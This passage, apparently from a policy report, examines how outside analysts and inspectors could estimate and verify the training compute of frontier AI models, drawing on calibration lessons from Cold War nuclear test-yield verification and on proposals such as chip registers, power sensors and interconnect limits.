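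Different methods for estimating training compute often rely on the same guesses. Chip sales and satellite images can each be used to estimate a developer's computing capacity, but an analyst then has to multiply either figure by the same guesses about the share of chips used, the length of the run and the utilisation. If those guesses have the ranges used earlier and capacity is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.93, so averaging them only reduces the error from a factor of 4.5 to 4.4. An estimate from spending records relies on most of the same guesses.

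Estimates that start from the model also share assumptions. A memory test and a price can each give a rough number of active parameters, but the analyst needs the same guess about training tokens to turn either into compute. If each gave active parameters to within a factor of 4, with independent errors, and the tokens were uncertain by a factor of 3, using both would reduce the error in compute from a factor of almost 6 to a factor of 4.4. Estimates from benchmark scores don't require a guess about tokens. But analysts calibrate both benchmarks and memory tests on open models, so both could be wrong for a closed developer that uses unusual methods.

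The most useful pair of estimates is one from the hardware and one from the model. If the first has an error of a factor of 4.5 and the second a factor of 6, their best weighted average has an error of a factor of 3.2 if they are independent and 4.1 if their correlation is 0.5. Even with the smaller error, a developer would have to understate its compute by a factor of about eight to have a 90% chance of being flagged.

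Agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because an analyst can choose assumptions until the estimates agree. This was a problem with Nesov's two matching calculations for Opus 4. Separate teams could reduce it by submitting their figures before seeing each other's.

A poor estimate adds little to a good one. The estimate for GPT-4.5 had an error of only about a factor of 2.4 because analysts could link the run to a particular site. Averaging it equally with an independent estimate that had a factor-of-6 error would raise the error to 2.7, and even the best weighting would lower it only to 2.2.

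### How calibration helped settle a dispute over nuclear tests

Averaging can't remove a bias that every estimate shares. An analyst can measure the bias by applying the method to a case where the true value is known, then correct later estimates for it.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev planned for this when they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, with its 150-kiloton limit, in July 1974. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, each country was to give the other the yields of two explosions from every geologically distinct testing area. This was to happen once both countries had ratified the treaty, but the United States didn't ratify it for years, so the exchange didn't take place until June 1988. Until then, American analysts had to estimate the yields of Soviet tests with the formula for Nevada.

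The Nevada formula was already known to risk large errors at other sites. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula put it at 300 kilotons. An Air Force review panel nevertheless recommended the inadequate 1977 correction because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That choice made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations.

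Officials also misinterpreted the random error. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be measured above 600. They blame opponents of a complete test ban for exaggerating the doubts. Both wanted further limits on testing. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account and the study's aren't independent. Evernden, who with Marsh made a similar case about the bias, had also taken part in the study's workshops.

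Better evidence came from a joint experiment in 1988, in which each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration favoured an on-site method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

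In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements, and concluded that this supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. In Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, which would have broken the treaty. American officials insisted the test was below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported a seismic estimate of 140. One explosion in each country couldn't establish the accuracy of either method, but the results gave little reason to think seismic estimates were much worse than on-site ones.

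In February 1990 the American government stopped describing past Soviet tests as "likely" violations, and in September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. Calibration was part of the reason, but the two governments had also negotiated new inspection rules, and the Cold War was ending.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated how much each improvement would help. The last column of this table applies the earlier test to those estimates, after converting them to 90% confidence:

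| Method | Error at 95% confidence | Yield with a 90% chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Usual American practice | Factor of 2 | 420 kilotons |
| Several seismic measures combined | Factor of 1.5–1.6 | 275–300 kilotons |
| Combined and calibrated | Factor of 1.3 | 220 kilotons |

### Calibrating estimates of training compute

A developer could provide a similar calibration by disclosing the training compute of a finished model. Analysts would estimate it without using the disclosed figure, then compare the two. If their estimate was four times too high, they would divide later estimates for that developer by about four. Nesov did this informally after Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models.

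The benefit of disclosure depends on how similar the estimation errors are from one model to the next. Suppose estimates have a factor-of-6 error, and the errors for two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8. One disclosed model would reduce the error for the next model to a factor of 2.9, and three would reduce it to 2.5. If the correlation were 0.5, one disclosure would reduce the error only to a factor of 4.7. Nobody has measured these correlations, because so few developers have disclosed the compute of closed models.

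Someone independent also has to check the disclosed figure. The treaty didn't provide for independent checks on the yields that the two countries would exchange, so many experts questioned the value of the data, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Similarly, if an AI developer declared half the true compute of its calibration model, analysts would apply the wrong correction to its later models and underestimate their compute by about a factor of 2.

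The check could be temporary. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that, once CORRTEX had confirmed the yields of a few explosions, seismic stations could estimate the yields of later ones without foreign staff at every test. A regulator could similarly audit the records of one training run and use the result to correct outside estimates of later runs.

The comparison with nuclear testing has limits, however. An explosion releases its energy in one place in a fraction of a second, and none of that energy can be diverted to another use. A data centre can train several models, run experiments and serve users at the same time, and training one model can involve several data centres over many months. An analyst with a calibrated measurement of a site's total computing power still has to find out how much of it went into one model.

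A correction for Nevada's hot rock also stays valid for decades because geology changes slowly, whereas training methods change every year. If a developer becomes six times as efficient in a year, a correction based on its previous model's performance could be off by a factor of six for its next model. Calibration would therefore work better for quantities that change more slowly, such as the share of its chips a developer normally gives to a large run, though even that can change quickly.

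The United States could also check whether the yields of more than 200 Soviet tests clustered at the legal limit. A developer may release only a few large models a year, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

### What limited access would reveal

Two reports on international agreements examine what inspectors could learn with a developer's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers how governments could locate AI chips and rule out large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into checks on declared work, undeclared work at known sites, and undeclared sites. Both assume that a powerful government is trying to deceive the inspectors, so they set a higher standard than a regulator would need for most companies.

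Neither report relies on satellite images alone. Scher and Thiergart think images could help find new data centres almost immediately, but would probably not show whether a building held AI chips. Baker and colleagues treat images, public information and data centre suppliers' records as supplements because a determined government could evade each one. They still see some value in making evasion harder. For example, a government that put a data centre under water to avoid satellites would need help from one of the few companies that know how to build one, and an employee there might report it.

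Chip manufacturers' records are more promising. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that can make advanced AI chips, so governments could register new chips at the factory and track them from owner to owner. Older chips are harder to track because nobody has kept a complete register of them, and smuggled chips would be missing from any register.

Inspectors could check a register without counting every chip. Suppose a developer had moved 3% of its registered chips to a secret site. If inspectors chose 100 chips from the register at random and asked to see them, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The developer must not be able to bring the chips back before the visit, so both reports also propose security cameras. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start such inspections within a year if they agreed to them, but that chips that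 securely report their own location were at least two years away.

But counting chips does little to test a declaration about one model. In the earlier example, the uncertainties in capacity, share, length and utilisation combined to a factor of 4.5. Access would reduce that error as follows:

| What the investigator knows | Remaining error | Understatement with a 90% chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
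| Outside evidence only | Factor of 4.5 | 14.5-fold |
| Also the exact number of chips | Factor of 4.3 | 13-fold |
| Also the run's share of the chips and its length | Factor of 1.7 | 2.6-fold |
| Also utilisation, to within a factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 | 1.4-fold |

Reliable records of which chips were used for the model, and when, improve estimates the most. The last row assumes accuracy that nobody has yet shown in practice, but that accuracy would make an investigator's error similar to the 30% margin the European Commission allows in declarations.

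The developer would supply those records, so inspectors would need to test them. Both reports propose repeating short segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. The developer would provide the code, data and saved copies of the model from random points in the run. This could confirm that the declared work took place and show how many operations each segment needed. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate results that pass the comparison, so inspectors would need further tests, some of which do not exist yet.

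Repeating declared work can't reveal work that the developer left out. For that, inspectors have to account for the rest of the chips' time. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe uses power sensors:

operations ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy

Energy use is easy to measure, but the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chips fetch data from memory. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to estimate that ratio accurately for a known kind of work. They also propose comparing the operations a developer declares with the number its chips could have performed if used efficiently. This would catch a developer that hid work, but it could also wrongly flag an inefficient one. If inspectors had assumed 40% utilisation for Beam's pretraining, its true operations would have accounted for only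 about a third of its chip time.

Inspectors would need very precise accounting to rule out a hidden run at a large developer. If Anthropic could perform 10^26 FLOP in three months with 2.7% of its chips, as estimated earlier for the end of 2025, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips may be suitable only where a small undeclared fraction doesn't matter, but at this scale a small fraction would be enough to cross California's threshold.

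Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing the chip time that inspectors have to account for. A developer would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but couldn't exchange data fast enough to pretrain a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras in place, without seeing the developer's code. The slow connections would also make it harder to serve images and video. They would do less to prevent reinforcement learning than pretraining, since chips that generate attempts at tasks do much the same work as chips that serve users.

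Staff could report what can't be learned from the hardware, including the training of a model that the developer never releases, so outsiders can't test it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. They propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Governments could set this up sooner than most of the technical checks, but how well it worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. A developer that automated more of its research would need fewer people.

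### Whether large sites can stay hidden

A leading developer could conceal a training run of 10^26 FLOP without a secret data centre, because it could do the run with a small share of its known chips. Secret data centres matter more for governments, smaller developers, and much larger runs.

Epoch AI argues that large AI data centres are easy to discover because their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would use about 6 MW, as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW, so the government might not need new buildings. A developer could then connect the clusters and train one model across them. Scher and Thiergart suppose that using 20 such clusters instead of one 100,000-chip site might cost 30% more, which a government could easily afford.

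These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern sites of different sizes. The next table gives the IT power needed for a three-month run at 20% of 8-bit peak, with chips as efficient as those at Abilene:

| Training compute | One site | Each of ten equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 260 MW | 26 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 26 MW | 2.6 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 MW | 0.26 MW |

Analysts would have a good chance of finding a 260 MW site, at least if they had some idea where to look. They would probably miss ten sites of 2.6 MW, since even the more optimistic published limit for satellite detection is about 10 MW. Splitting the training across sites makes it harder to see from above but doesn't reduce the number of chips, so both reports put more weight on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for buildings.

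Falling compute needs strengthen the case for tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, while the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Together, these trends cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that needs a 26 MW site now would need about 5 MW in a year and 1 MW in two. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate would make the decline faster.

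A run of 10^26 FLOP takes the same number of operations however good the developer's methods are, so if the threshold stays fixed, only better chips would shrink the site, from 26 MW to about 10 MW in two years. But regulators may lower the threshold as smaller runs produce more capable models. Anthropic already wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, and a run of that size could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

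More compute still produces better models when methods are equal, so the strongest models may still need large sites. Images and power records could then remain useful for watching the frontier, even after smaller developers can match older models with a few thousand chips. Baker and colleagues don't expect inspections to prevent this indefinitely, but they think inspections could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before many others have them.
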